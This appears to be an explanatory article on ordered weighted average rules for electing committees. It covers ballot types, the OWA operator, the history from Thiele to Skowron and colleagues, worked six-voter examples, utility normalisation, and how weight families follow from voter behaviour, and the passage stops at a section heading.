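# Ordered weighted average rules for choosing committees: numerical utilities, rankings and the intrinsic utility vector

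## Committee elections, ballots and ordered weighted averages

An ordered weighted average (OWA) rule elects a committee of exactly k winners from m candidates, with k fixed before the vote. It uses each voter's utilities, which are numbers for how much she values each candidate. To score a possible committee for a voter, the rule sorts her utilities for its members from highest to lowest, multiplies each one by a weight that depends on its place in the sorted list, and adds the results. The committee with the highest total score over all voters wins. These rules belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Much of the recent work on them comes from computational social choice, which combines social choice theory with computer science.

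A committee here can be a parliament, a shortlist for a job, or the handful of films an airline offers on long-distance flights. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2015) uses these three cases to show that a good outcome in one can be a poor outcome in another. In a parliament, each member should represent roughly the same number of voters. In hiring, an applicant who makes a shortlist of four should also make a shortlist of five. The airline wants every passenger to find something to watch, and does not mind if one film draws far more viewers than another. If two applicants are nearly identical, a hiring panel should typically invite both or neither, but an airline that carries two nearly identical films has probably wasted a slot.

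A small election from Lackner and Skowron (2020), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, shows how the aims of a committee election can conflict. One hundred voters must fill three seats from five candidates. Sixty-six of them approve of a, b and c, thirty-three approve only of d, and one approves only of e. The committee {a, b, c} has the three most-approved candidates but leaves 34 voters with nobody they approve of. The committee {a, d, e} gives every voter someone they approve of, but one of its seats serves a single voter. With {a, b, d}, the group that makes up about two thirds of the voters gets two thirds of the seats. *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections* (2024) calls these three aims individual excellence, diversity and proportionality, which are now the usual names. Each committee is a defensible choice, and a large part of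 the appeal of OWA rules is that changing the weights is enough to move from one aim to another.

### Numbers, rankings and approvals

A rule can use only the information that voters put on their ballots. Suppose a passenger values five films at 10, 9, 3, 1 and 0. On a numerical ballot, she reports those five numbers. On a ranking ballot, she lists the films from best to worst without the numbers. On an approval ballot, she marks as many films as she likes, perhaps the first two, which amounts to giving those films a utility of 1 and the rest 0. The collection of all voters' ballots is the profile.

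Rankings and approval ballots lose different information about utilities. A second passenger with utilities 10, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the same films would submit the same ranking as the first, although she likes her second choice much less than her favourite. She might well approve only her favourite, in which case the two passengers' approval ballots would differ. But the first passenger's approval ballot doesn't show which of her two approved films she prefers.

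Numerical utilities keep the most information and require the strongest assumption. In *Finding a Collective Set of Items*, whose model the rest of this subject builds on, Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang (2014) assume that the numbers are comparable between people. The conference version (Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang, 2015) explains that if one person's number for an item is twice another's, she likes the item twice as much. They neither cap nor rescale the numbers, so a voter with strong feelings can have high and varied utilities while an indifferent one has low utilities throughout. The first voter then has more influence on the result.

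A ranking avoids comparisons of preference strength between people, but it doesn't always show which of two committees a voter prefers. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) gives an example with six candidates and two seats. A voter ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, e, f, from best to worst. She might prefer the committee {a, f}, which contains her favourite and her least favourite, or {b, d}, which contains two candidates she likes fairly well. The paper points out that the only sure way to find out is to ask her. A rule that uses only the ranking has to settle the question by some convention.

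Approval ballots take much less thought than rankings, because voters only sort candidates into two groups instead of ordering all of them. Lackner and Skowron count this among the main practical advantages of approval ballots, and note that scientific societies often vote this way. However, an approval ballot doesn't show whether a voter who leaves a candidate unmarked is neutral about him or dreads his election.

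None of the three ballots lets a voter report that two candidates would work well together, or that she would accept either of them but never both. The model assumes separable preferences, meaning that a candidate's worth to a voter does not depend on who else wins. This assumption is mostly harmless when choosing films, but it is a real simplification when choosing a board of directors.

### The ordered weighted average of a list

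The ordered weighted average, the operator that gives the rules their name, works on any list of numbers. It sorts the numbers from highest to lowest, multiplies each by the weight for its position, and adds the results. For example, the list 4, 10, 1, 7, 3 is sorted into 10, 7, 4, 3, 1. With weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the result is 4 + 2.1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0 = 7.2.

Different weights turn the same procedure into several familiar statistics:

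| Weights | Result for the list 4, 10, 1, 7, 3 | Familiar name |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | maximum |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | minimum |
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | median |
| (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5) | 5 | mean |
| (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) | about 4.67 | mean without the two extremes |

For a list of even length, the median puts a weight of one half on each of the two middle positions. Fodor, Marichal and Roubens give all of these cases in *Characterization of Some Aggregation Functions Arising from Multicriteria Decision Making Problems*. They sort in ascending order, so their first weight goes to the smallest number. The committee literature sorts in descending order, so comparing the two requires reversing the list of weights.

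Unlike an ordinary weighted average, this one sorts the utilities before applying the weights. Suppose the five numbers are one passenger's utilities for films 1 to 5, in that order, and attach the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to the films themselves. The result is 5.5. A second passenger has the same five utilities but for different films, with 10, 4, 7, 1 and 3 for films 1 to 5. Her result is higher, at 6.7, because she likes film 1, which carries a large weight. Under the ordered version both passengers get 7.2.

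In some problems it is right to give fixed weights to named items. A person choosing a car may care more about price than about colour, and price should then carry more weight whatever the scores are. In an election, fixed weights would favour some candidates before anyone had voted. Ordered weighted average rules therefore attach each weight to a position in a voter's sorted list, so a candidate who takes the first weight for one voter may take the last for another. A candidate's weight can also change for a single voter. If the film worth 10 drops out of the selection, the film worth 7 moves up and takes the first weight, although the voter's opinion of it has not changed.

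Fodor and colleagues show that ordered weighted averages are the only functions with four particular properties, which is a reason to choose them over other ways of reducing a list to one number. The order in which the numbers are listed must not matter, raising a number must never lower the result, and a list of identical numbers must return that number. The fourth property is more technical and applies when two sorted lists are added position by position. The second list must contribute an amount that does not depend on the first, and rescaling the first list must rescale its part of the result by the same factor. The first three properties are hard to object to, so a person who dislikes the operator will probably want to give up the fourth, which makes the operator additive.

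The third property holds because the classical definition requires the weights to sum to 1, which also keeps the result between the smallest and the largest number. Work on committees usually drops this requirement. Weights of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) give the sum, 25, while weights of one fifth give the mean, 5. Both always put lists of equal length in the same order, since only the proportions between the weights matter for choosing a winner. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) instead scales the weights so that the first is 1.

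### From Thiele to a single model

The idea is older than its name. Janson (2016) recounts in *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* that Swedish voters in the late nineteenth century elected several members at once by the Block Vote, in which each voter named as many people as there were seats and the people with the most votes won. Once parties began to organize, it became clear that this method tends to give every seat to the largest party, so reformers looked for a more proportional one. The mathematician Edvard Phragmén published a proposal in 1894, and the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele answered with another in 1895. Both wanted voters to keep choosing individual people rather than party lists.

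Thiele supposed that a voter gains some satisfaction from the first candidate on her ballot who wins a seat, a possibly different amount from the second, and so on. He argued that the right amounts depend on the purpose of the election. For a governing body, each further member matters as much as the first, so the amounts are 1, 1, 1 and so on. For a committee investigating a question from all sides, several members with the same opinion are no more useful than one, so the amounts are 1, 0, 0 and so on. Elections of representatives for a whole society lie between these extremes, and for them Thiele proposed 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the weights used in the rule later called proportional approval voting.

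Thiele's satisfaction is an ordered weighted average of an approval ballot. Each winner the voter approved gets a 1, each other winner gets a 0, and the operator sorts these values in decreasing order. If a voter approved two of the three winners, the list is 1, 1, 0, and the operator returns the first weight plus the second, which equals Thiele's satisfaction.

Janson also reports an early objection from a critic named Tenow, that Thiele seems to have judged the methods by whether their results were desirable. In that case, the "satisfaction" is a fiction chosen to produce those results. Janson rightly sets the objection aside as irrelevant to the mathematics, but it raises a fair question for anyone who proposes a set of weights. The weights may describe how much voters really benefit from a second or third representative, or they may be a device for getting a certain kind of committee,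 and these two claims need different evidence.

Chamberlin and Courant (1983) introduced rankings to this line of work in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*. They thought that social choice theory had neglected representation, and they wanted a method that considered how representative a body is in its debates as well as in its final votes. Their method is a variant of the Borda rule, in which a voter gives each candidate one point for every candidate she ranks below him. In their version, each voter's score for a committee counts only the member she ranks highest. As an ordered weighted average, this rule has weights 1, 0, 0 and so on.

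The operator came from a different field, multicriteria decision making. Yager (1988) introduced it in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking* to evaluate options that score well on some criteria and badly on others. It allows for standards between requiring an option to meet all the criteria and requiring it to meet at least one. By the mid-1990s people had applied the operator to neural networks, databases and group decisions. In *Ordered Weighted Averaging Operators 1988–2014*, Emrouznejad and Marra use citations to trace the large literature that followed back to Yager's article.

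Skowron and colleagues brought these lines of work together. They set out to generalize Chamberlin and Courant's rule, borrowed the operator from multicriteria decision making, and found that proportional approval voting fitted the same framework. Their paper uses the terms "agents" and "items" instead of "voters" and "candidates" because they also had library journals and public facilities in mind. At about the same time, other researchers applied the operator to voting, but they used it to average across voters, for instance to give extra weight to the worst off. Skowron and colleagues apply it to each voter's list of utilities for the committee members, then add up the totals for all voters. In *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods*, Brill, Laslier and Skowron (2016) credit the resulting class of rules jointly to Thiele, Yager and the 2014 model, which seems the fairest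 attribution. The model remains in use. *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules* (2026) studies how proportional the model's ranking-based rules are.

### Two readings of the model

Skowron and colleagues sometimes have every voter supply numerical utilities and sometimes have voters supply only approvals or rankings, from which the rule derives the utilities. *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (Xia, 2025) distinguishes the cardinal OWA rule, which takes numerical utilities as input, from the ordinal OWA rule, which takes rankings and converts all of them to utilities with one fixed list of numbers, the intrinsic utility vector. Formally, the ordinal rule is a special case of the cardinal rule, since the two proceed identically after the conversion. In practice, they require very different things of voters and of the person who designs the election.

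The designer chooses the ballot, the weights and, if the ballot is a ranking, the vector. The vector and the weights can each change which committee counts as better for a voter, even if her ranking stays the same. With Borda points, the voter who ranked six candidates from a to f gives 5 to a, 4 to b, and so on down to 0 for f. If both members of a committee count equally, {b, d} is worth 6 to her and {a, f} only 5. If only her favourite member counts, {a, f} wins by 5 to 4. If the weights are equal but the vector is 10, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, as if her first choice stood far above the rest, {a, f} wins by 10 to 6. With a numerical ballot, she would have supplied the six numbers herself, and the designer would have had only the weights left to choose.

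## Choosing a committee from numerical utilities

Under the cardinal rule, each of the n voters reports a number for each of the m candidates. If $w_j$ is the weight for position j and $u_i^{(j)}(S)$ stands for voter i's j-th highest utility among the members of committee S, the score of S is

$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,u_i^{(j)}(S).$$

Several committees can share the highest score, and the election then needs a separate way to break the tie.

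The weights appear only in the inner sum, which is one voter's utility from the committee. The outer sum has no weights, so a point of utility counts the same whichever voter receives it. Skowron and colleagues call this the utilitarian view. They left an egalitarian version, which would judge a committee by its worst-off voter, for later work.

### Six voters and three seats

Skowron and colleagues illustrate the rule with six voters, six candidates and three seats:

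| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 | a6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1–3 (each) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Voters 4–5 (each) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Voter 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

For the committee {a1, a2, a6}, voters 1 to 3 have the sorted utilities 5, 4 and 1. With the weights (2, 1, 0), each of them contributes 2 × 5 + 4 = 14. Voters 4 and 5 have 5, 4 and 0, so they also contribute 14 each. Voter 6 has 3, 1 and 0 and contributes 7. The committee's score is 42 + 28 + 7 = 77, the highest of the 20 possible committees.

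Other weights elect other committees from the same table. The winning score for each list of weights is in bold:

| Committee | Weights (2, 1, 0) | Weights (1, 1, 1) | Weights (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a1, a2, a6} | **77** | 52 | 28 |
| {a1, a2, a3} | 70 | **53** | 26 |
| {a1, a5, a6} | 75 | 50 | **30** |

With equal weights, sorting makes no difference, and the amount a candidate adds to a committee's score doesn't depend on the other members. Candidate a1 adds 23, a2 and a3 add 15 each, a6 adds 14, a5 adds 13 and a4 adds 10, so the committee {a1, a2, a3} wins. With weights (1, 0, 0), only each voter's favourite committee member counts. The committee {a1, a5, a6} contains every voter's first choice, so it gets the maximum score of 30.

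The weights (2, 1, 0) fall between these cases. Replacing a3 with a6 in the committee {a1, a2, a3} raises the score from 70 to 77. Voters 4 and 5 gain 4 points each because a6 is their favourite, and voter 6 loses 1 point. Voters 1 to 3 lose nothing because they already have two members they prefer to a3 and the third weight is zero. If a5 also replaced a2, voter 6 would gain 4 points, but voters 1 to 3 would lose a total of 6.

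The runners-up under (2, 1, 0) are {a1, a2, a4} and {a1, a5, a6}, with 75 points each. Skowron and colleagues also list {a1, a2, a5} at 75, but its score is actually 42 + 18 + 13 = 73. This error does not affect the winner.

### Shifting and stretching one voter's utilities

Suppose voter 6 adds 10 to all six of her numbers. Her sorted order stays the same, and every committee gains 10 × (2 + 1 + 0) = 30 points. The same committee still wins, with 107 points against 105 for each runner-up. In general, adding a constant b to one voter's utilities adds b times the sum of the weights to every committee's score, because all committees have the same size. If the rule could also choose how many members to elect, adding a large constant would favor bigger committees.

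Multiplying one voter's utilities by a positive number, however, can change the winning committee, even though every voter's ranking stays the same. Suppose voter 6 multiplies hers by 10, giving 0, 30, 20, 40, 50 and 10. Under (2, 1, 0), the old winner {a1, a2, a6} now gets 140 points, 70 from voter 6 and 70 from the other voters. The new winner is {a1, a4, a5} with 198 points, 140 of them from voter 6. Before the change, this committee had 72 points and four others had more.

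A factor of 10 is more than she needs. For any factor below 1.5, the winner is {a1, a2, a6}, which would also win if she didn't vote. Between 1.5 and 2, {a1, a2, a4} and {a1, a5, a6} tie for first place. Above 2, the winner is always {a1, a4, a5}, which contains her two favourites and the candidate the other five voters like most overall. Multiplying every voter's utilities by the same factor, however, would only change the unit.

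The rule therefore requires us to compare gains and losses in utility between voters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls unit comparability. Two sets of utilities carry the same information if we can turn one into the other by multiplying every voter's utilities by the same positive factor and adding a constant that may differ between voters. Under this assumption, we can say that one voter gains twice as much as another from replacing a3 with a6, but not that one voter is better off than another.

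Skowron and colleagues assume more than this when they take a doubled number to mean liking an item twice as much. Their reading requires a meaningful zero, while the choice of winner depends only on differences between utilities. Zero does matter for statements about proportions. The runners-up had 97.4% of the winning score before voter 6 added her constant and 98.1% afterwards, although no one's preferences had changed. Distortion is a ratio of this kind, so anyone who uses it has to decide what zero means.

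### Putting voters on a common scale

Electing {a1, a4, a5} may be right if voter 6 really cares ten times as much as the others, but it is hard to defend if she merely writes larger numbers. A common response is to normalise, or rescale each voter's utilities to a standard size before applying the rule. Under unit sum, which *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* assumes, each voter's utilities add up to 1. Under unit range, as defined in *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (2015), each voter's best candidate is worth 1 and her worst 0. Either method cancels the factor of 10 and restores {a1, a2, a6}.

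*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects researchers' reasons for normalising utilities. The main one is fairness. If each voter has a total utility of 1 to spread over the candidates, each has something like one vote, whereas an unnormalised sum favours whoever has the largest numbers. Normalising also stops voters from gaining influence simply by inflating their ballots. Another reason, which Aziz calls "somewhat 'self-serving'", is convenience, since researchers can prove few useful guarantees about total welfare when utilities have no bound.

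Aziz adds a justification that avoids comparisons between people. Suppose a committee reaches 80% of the best possible normalised total. No other committee can then give every voter at least 1.25 times as much utility, and some voter more than that, because its total would exceed the best possible one. This guarantee still holds if individual voters' utilities are later rescaled, since rescaling multiplies a voter's utility from both committees by the same factor. But the guarantee is too weak to settle the dispute over voter 6, which is about whether to elect {a1, a2, a6} or {a1, a4, a5}. Both pass even the strictest version, in which no other committee is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

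The case against normalising utilities is strongest when they measure a real quantity. In one of Skowron and colleagues' examples, a library is choosing journals, and a reader's utility can be the average number of articles she reads in an issue. Rescaling would give someone who reads almost nothing as much influence as someone who reads everything. The fairness argument for normalising seems much stronger in a parliamentary election, where nobody can measure such quantities and people expect equal votes.

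A designer who decides to normalise still has to choose a method, and different methods can select different committees. In the six-voter table they all select the same one, because each voter uses each number from 0 to 5 once. Now suppose voter 6 still gives 5 to a5 and 4 to a4 but gives 0 to the other four. Her range is the same as everyone else's, so unit range doesn't change her relative influence, and {a1, a5, a6} wins under (2, 1, 0). But her numbers add up to 9 and everyone else's to 15, so unit sum increases hers by two thirds relative to theirs, and {a1, a4, a5} wins.

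Unit sum assumes that all voters have the same total amount of concern, so a voter who cares about fewer candidates cares more about each. On approval ballots, a voter who approves two candidates gives each one half, and a voter who approves five gives each one fifth. Unit range leaves approval ballots unchanged. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) treats approval utilities as a special case of unit range.

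Unit sum also makes the result depend again on constants added to a voter's utilities. If voter 6 adds 10 to each number in the original table, her total rises from 15 to 75, and the differences between her normalized utilities become a fifth as large. A voter who likes every candidate therefore loses influence to one who likes only a few. This makes sense only if zero means the same thing to all voters.

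Unit range treats the difference between a voter's worst and best candidates as equally important for every voter. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan in 1951, apparently from conversation. Adding up utilities on this scale is known as relative utilitarianism, and Karni and Weymark list six earlier papers that derive it from axioms. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, show that it is the only method to satisfy a weakened version of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. The meaning of the scale differs between derivations; *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out that one uses an impartiality axiom to support comparisons between people, while others do without such comparisons.

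According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Hausman objects that matching people's best and worst outcomes may make comparisons possible without making them fair, because some people have expensive tastes. It is not obvious that someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar should count as equally well off when each gets what they want. A similar worry arises in an election when a voter finds all the candidates nearly equal, because unit range scaling gives her slight preferences as much weight as another voter's strong ones.

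*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes a different objection from Amartya Sen, that other scales look just as symmetrical, such as one that sets the worst alternative at 0 and the sum over all alternatives at 1. The paper argues for giving every person's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. It formalises "equal say" in two ways and finds that, of the methods it considers, only equal variance follows from reasonable assumptions under both.

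Committee elections add a complication, because the voters are choosing between committees. Under (2, 1, 0), voters 1 to 5 get between 5 and 14 points from a committee, while the changed voter 6 gets between 0 and 14. A designer who wants all voters to have the same range over possible outcomes has to shrink her numbers. Holding the other five voters fixed, the methods treat her as follows:

| What the method makes equal | Voter 6's utilities multiplied by | Winner under (2, 1, 0) |
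|---|---|---|
| Range over committees | 0.64 | {a1, a5, a6} |
| Variance over candidates | 0.80 | {a1, a5, a6} |
| Range over candidates | 1 | {a1, a5, a6} |
| Sum over candidates | 1.67 | {a1, a4, a5} |

Her influence under the last method is about 2.6 times her influence under the first, although each has some claim to treat voters equally.

Normalising also makes the result depend on which other candidates are standing. In one example, a seventh candidate, a7, joins those in the original table. Voters 1 to 5 place him 10 points below their least favourite, and voter 6 gives him the same low utility as a1. Without normalisation, adding him doesn't change the winning committee. Under unit-range normalisation, the five voters' original utilities now cover only a third of their scale, so voter 6 counts three times as much as before relative to them. The winning committee changes from {a1,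 a2, a6} to {a1, a4, a5}, even though a7 is far from winning a seat.

The abstract of Dhillon and Mertens opens with a quotation that accepts this dependence. If comparisons between people have to rest on their own preferences, the strength of a preference between two alternatives can only be seen relative to other alternatives. One can still choose those other alternatives carefully. *Quantifying Inefficiency* proposes a measure that normalises over the Pareto frontier, the set of alternatives from which no switch would make one person better off without making another worse off. Applied to candidates, this would exclude a7, because every voter prefers a4 to him, and {a1, a2, a6} would win again.

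### Weights across members and weights across voters

The cardinal rule applies weights across committee members, so its list of weights has one entry per seat, and (1, 0, ..., 0) counts only a voter's favourite member. It is easy to confuse with other rules called OWA that apply the operator across voters, usually to favour those who do badly from the committee. Their list has one entry per voter, and (1, 0, ..., 0) usually counts only the least satisfied voter.

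The rules can choose different committees even with only two voters, three candidates and two seats. In one example, voter 1 values candidates a, b and c at 10, 7 and 3, and voter 2 values them at 0, 2 and 3.

| Committee | All members count, sum over voters | Only the favourite member counts, sum over voters | All members count, only the worst-off voter counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 17 + 2 = **19** | 10 + 2 = 12 | 2 |
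| {a, c} | 13 + 3 = 16 | 10 + 3 = **13** | 3 |
| {b, c} | 10 + 5 = 15 | 7 + 3 = 10 | **5** |

Moving the weight towards each voter's favourite member helps voter 2 a little here, because voter 1 no longer gains from having both a and b. But it doesn't give voter 2 priority for being badly off. A committee whose best members are worth 10 to one voter and 1 to the other would still beat one whose best members are worth 5 to both, and only weights across voters can reverse that.

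Favouring the worst off also requires comparing levels of utility between voters, which the cardinal OWA rule never does. If voter 2 adds 10 to each of her utilities, both rules that sum over voters elect the same committees as before. Under the third rule, voter 2 now gets 22, 23 or 25 points, so voter 1 becomes the worst-off voter for every committee and the winner changes from {b, c} to {a, b}. A rule that gives positive but unequal weights to all voters needs comparable levels to sort the voters and comparable units to add up their utilities.

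In *OWA-Based Extensions of the Chamberlin–Courant Rule*, Elkind and Ismaili apply the weights to voters, ordered from least to most satisfied, and call the approach of Skowron and colleagues "orthogonal" to theirs. A voter's utility in their model is her score for her favourite committee member. In one example with six voters, two seats and Borda points, the ordinary Chamberlin-Courant rule elects a committee with a total utility of 27 but leaves one voter with only 2. A variant that first maximises the lowest utility, and uses the total only to break ties, elects a committee with a total of 26 that gives every voter at least 3. The weights can also favour the more satisfied voters. For example, conference organisers choosing snacks might give zero weight to the least satisfied participants if they can make separate arrangements for a few picky eaters.

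Amanatidis, Barrot and colleagues (2015), in *Multiple Referenda and Multiwinner Elections Using Hamming Distances*, apply a similar rule to approval ballots. They count the candidates on which a committee and each voter's ballot differ, sort these distances from largest to smallest, and elect the committee with the lowest weighted sum. Barrot, Lang and Yokoo (2017), in *Manipulation of Hamming-based Approval Voting for Multiple Referenda and Committee Elections*, use the Pigou-Dalton principle to explain why such weights should normally not increase along the list. According to this principle, a more equal distribution of utility is better when all else is equal.

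Putting all the weight on the worst-off voter can give that voter a lot of power. In an example from Amanatidis and colleagues, twenty voters approve a and b, one approves c and d, and there are two seats to fill. The rule elects one candidate from each pair, so the committee differs from every voter's ballot on two candidates. Electing {a, b} would match twenty ballots exactly but differ from the lone voter's on all four candidates. Intermediate weights are meant largely to reduce a single voter's power.

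Concern for equality can also reduce efficiency. Suppose there is one seat, and two voters value candidate a at 10 and 0, b at 0 and 10, and c at 4 and 4. A rule that maximizes the worst-off voter's utility elects c, although tossing a coin between a and b would give each voter 5 on average. *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (2026) studies such conflicts by examining whether a fractional mixture of candidates could give every voter more utility than the elected committee. Some rules give strictly less credit for each additional unit of utility a voter receives. The paper proves that every such rule elects an inefficient committee in some election when each voter's utility for a committee is the sum of their utilities for its members.

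## What the weights say about a voter's benefit from a committee

The weights describe how a voter uses a committee, so each list of weights suits a particular kind of voter. A passenger who values the three films in selection A at 10, 3 and 0, and the three in selection B at 7, 5 and 4, is better off with A if she watches one film and with B if she watches all three. Skowron and colleagues catalogue the main families, shown here for three seats:

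| Family | Example | A voter for whom it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | (1, 1, 1) | Benefits fully from every member, or deals with one at random |
| First only | (1, 0, 0) | Uses only her favourite member |
| Best t, here t = 2 | (1, 1, 0) | Uses her two favourites and ignores the third |
| Harmonic | (1, 1/2, 1/3) | Gains half as much from a second equally good member as from the first, and a third as much from a third |
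| Arithmetic | (3, 2, 1) | Is equally likely to use none, one, two or all three |
| Geometric | (4, 2, 1) | Uses the best member available, when each is available half the time |
| Median | (0, 1, 0) | Needs a majority of the members on her side |
| Last only | (0, 0, 1) | Expects to end up with her least favourite member |
| Hurwicz | (0.7, 0, 0.3) | Looks only at the best and the worst member |

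### Deriving weights from behaviour

Several of these families follow from simple assumptions about what people do with the items they get. The geometric weights come from a library. A reader wants a journal, but someone else may have borrowed it. Suppose each journal is on the shelf with probability p, independently of the others, and she reads the best one she finds. She reads her i-th favourite only if it is there and the i − 1 journals she prefers are not, which happens with probability

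$$p(1-p)^{i-1}.$$

Her expected utility is then an ordered weighted average with these probabilities as weights. For p = 1/2 the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, in the same proportions as (4, 2, 1). If journals are almost always available, say p = 0.9, the weights are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009, and her expected utility depends almost entirely on her favourite. If they are rarely available, say p = 0.1, the weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, so her second and third choices count almost as much as her favourite.

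Arithmetic weights can describe a passenger who may fall asleep before watching all k films. Suppose she watches her favourites first, and the number she gets through is equally likely to be anything from 0 to k. She sees her i-th favourite if she watches at least i films, which happens in k − i + 1 of the k + 1 equally likely cases, so its weight is (k − i + 1)/(k + 1). With three films, the weights are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, or (3, 2, 1) after rescaling. Arithmetic weights also include flatter lists such as (5, 4, 3), which suit someone who is more likely to watch everything.

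The weights are constant if a voter deals with a committee member chosen at random. For example, if a letter to the committee goes to a random member, each of the k members answers it with probability 1/k. If the member is chosen at random from only the voter's t favourites, the weights form the best-t list.

A voter who has no idea how the committee will assign a member to her cannot work out any probabilities, so Skowron and colleagues borrow two criteria from decision theory under complete uncertainty. Under the Wald criterion, she judges a committee by its worst outcome, so all the weight goes to her least favourite member. Under the Hurwicz criterion, she mixes the best and worst outcomes, with weights (λ, 0, ..., 0, 1 − λ). With λ = 0.7, selection A scores 7 and selection B scores 6.1, regardless of the middle film. If she knows that she will get one of her t favourites, the worst outcome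 is her t-th favourite, and its weight moves to position t. These weights describe her attitude to risk more than her use of the committee, so they are harder to check by observing her behaviour.

Another derivation assumes that a passenger watches every film she values above some threshold θ. If her values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the weight for position i is the probability that at least i of the k films pass:

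$$w_i=\sum_{j=i}^{k}\binom{k}{j}(1-\theta)^{j}\theta^{k-j}.$$

(The paper's formula misprints j as i inside the sum.) With three films and a threshold of 1/2, the weights are 7/8, 1/2 and 1/8. This derivation fits the cardinal rule poorly, because a designer who has the passenger's actual utilities can see which films pass the threshold. It makes more sense when the designer knows only her ranking.

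### Picky and greedy customers

Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018), in *Committee Scoring Rules*, use a T-shirt shop to show how different customers call for different rules. The shop has room to display k of the m designs on the market and wants to sell as many shirts as possible. Each customer ranks all m designs and considers a shirt very good if it is among her top k. A picky customer buys a shirt only if it is her favourite of all the designs. A greedy customer buys every very good shirt on display. A one-shirt customer buys a single shirt, provided it is very good. A snobbish customer buys a shirt only if everything on display is very good. With three shirts on display, they buy the following numbers:

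| Customer's ranks for the three shirts | Picky | Greedy | One-shirt | Snobbish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A shop with only picky customers should use SNTV to choose its designs, and a shop with only greedy customers should use Bloc. A shop with only one-shirt customers should use a version of the Chamberlin-Courant rule that gives a utility of 1 to each customer's top k designs and 0 to the rest.

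The greedy, one-shirt and snobbish customers all have these same utilities of 1 and 0 and differ only in their weights, which are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) respectively. The picky customer has different utilities, since she values only one design. The weights (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) give the same result for her, because the display can contain at most one design she values. The utilities therefore represent how choosy a person is about single candidates, and the weights represent how quickly she has had enough.

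Harmonic weights fit a customer who buys the best shirt on display for certain, the second best with probability 1/2, the third best with probability 1/3 and so on, provided each shirt she buys is in her top 10%. If exactly three shirts qualify, she buys 11/6 shirts on average.

Some plausible customers can't be described by any list of weights. Suppose a customer buys two shirts if both are in her top 1%, and otherwise buys one if it is in her top 10%. She holds her second purchase to a stricter standard than her first, whereas an OWA rule gives a shirt the same utility in every position and changes only the weight that multiplies it. Faliszewski and colleagues define a wider class of "decomposable" rules, which can describe her because they use a separate list of utilities for each position.

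### Why non-increasing weights mean diminishing benefit

Any list of weights that never increases from one position to the next is a mixture of best-t lists. For example,

$$(2,1,0)=(1,0,0)+(1,1,0).$$

In the election with six voters, the committee {a1, a2, a6} scores 28 under (1, 0, 0) and 49 under (1, 1, 0), which add up to its score of 77 under (2, 1, 0). In general, let $b_t$ be the list with t ones followed by zeros, and let $w_{k+1}=0$. Then

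$$w=\sum_{t=1}^{k}(w_t-w_{t+1})\,b_t.$$

Every $b_t$ with t at least j contributes to position j, and these contributions add up to $w_j$. If the weights are non-negative and never increase, no coefficient is negative. But the median list (0, 1, 0) can only be written with subtraction, as (1, 1, 0) minus (1, 0, 0).

After rescaling so that the first weight is 1, the coefficients add up to 1 and work like probabilities. Each one is the chance that a voter uses exactly her t favourite members. For (3, 2, 1), the chances of using one, two or three members are equal. For harmonic weights with three seats, they are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, which is rather odd because the voter is twice as likely to use all three members as exactly two. With ten seats, the harmonic voter uses only her favourite half the time and all ten members a tenth of the time. The main argument for harmonic weights, that they lead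 to proportional representation, doesn't depend on anyone behaving this way.

The mixture also explains why non-increasing weights express diminishing benefit. If a voter counts only her t favourite members, a new member helps her only by displacing the t-th, and she gains the difference between their utilities. If the committee already had additional members, its t-th best would be at least as good, so the newcomer would add the same or less. Since this holds for every best-t list, it holds for every mixture of them. Skowron and colleagues use this argument to prove that benefit is submodular, meaning that gains diminish, whenever the weights never increase. Submodularity makes it easier to find a good committee by computer. *More Efforts Towards Fixed-Parameter Approximability of Multiwinner Rules* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proves the converse for approval ballots, that gains do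 not always diminish if any weight is larger than the one before it.

Skowron and colleagues give an example with other weights, in which only a voter's second-best committee member counts. The voter values a, b, c and d at 10, 9, 2 and 1. Adding a to {c, d} raises her benefit from 1 to 2, while adding a to {b, c, d} raises it from 2 to 9. For this voter a and b are complements, because neither is worth much without the other. This would be strange for films but is quite natural for a committee that takes votes.

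### Voters who care about the committee's decisions

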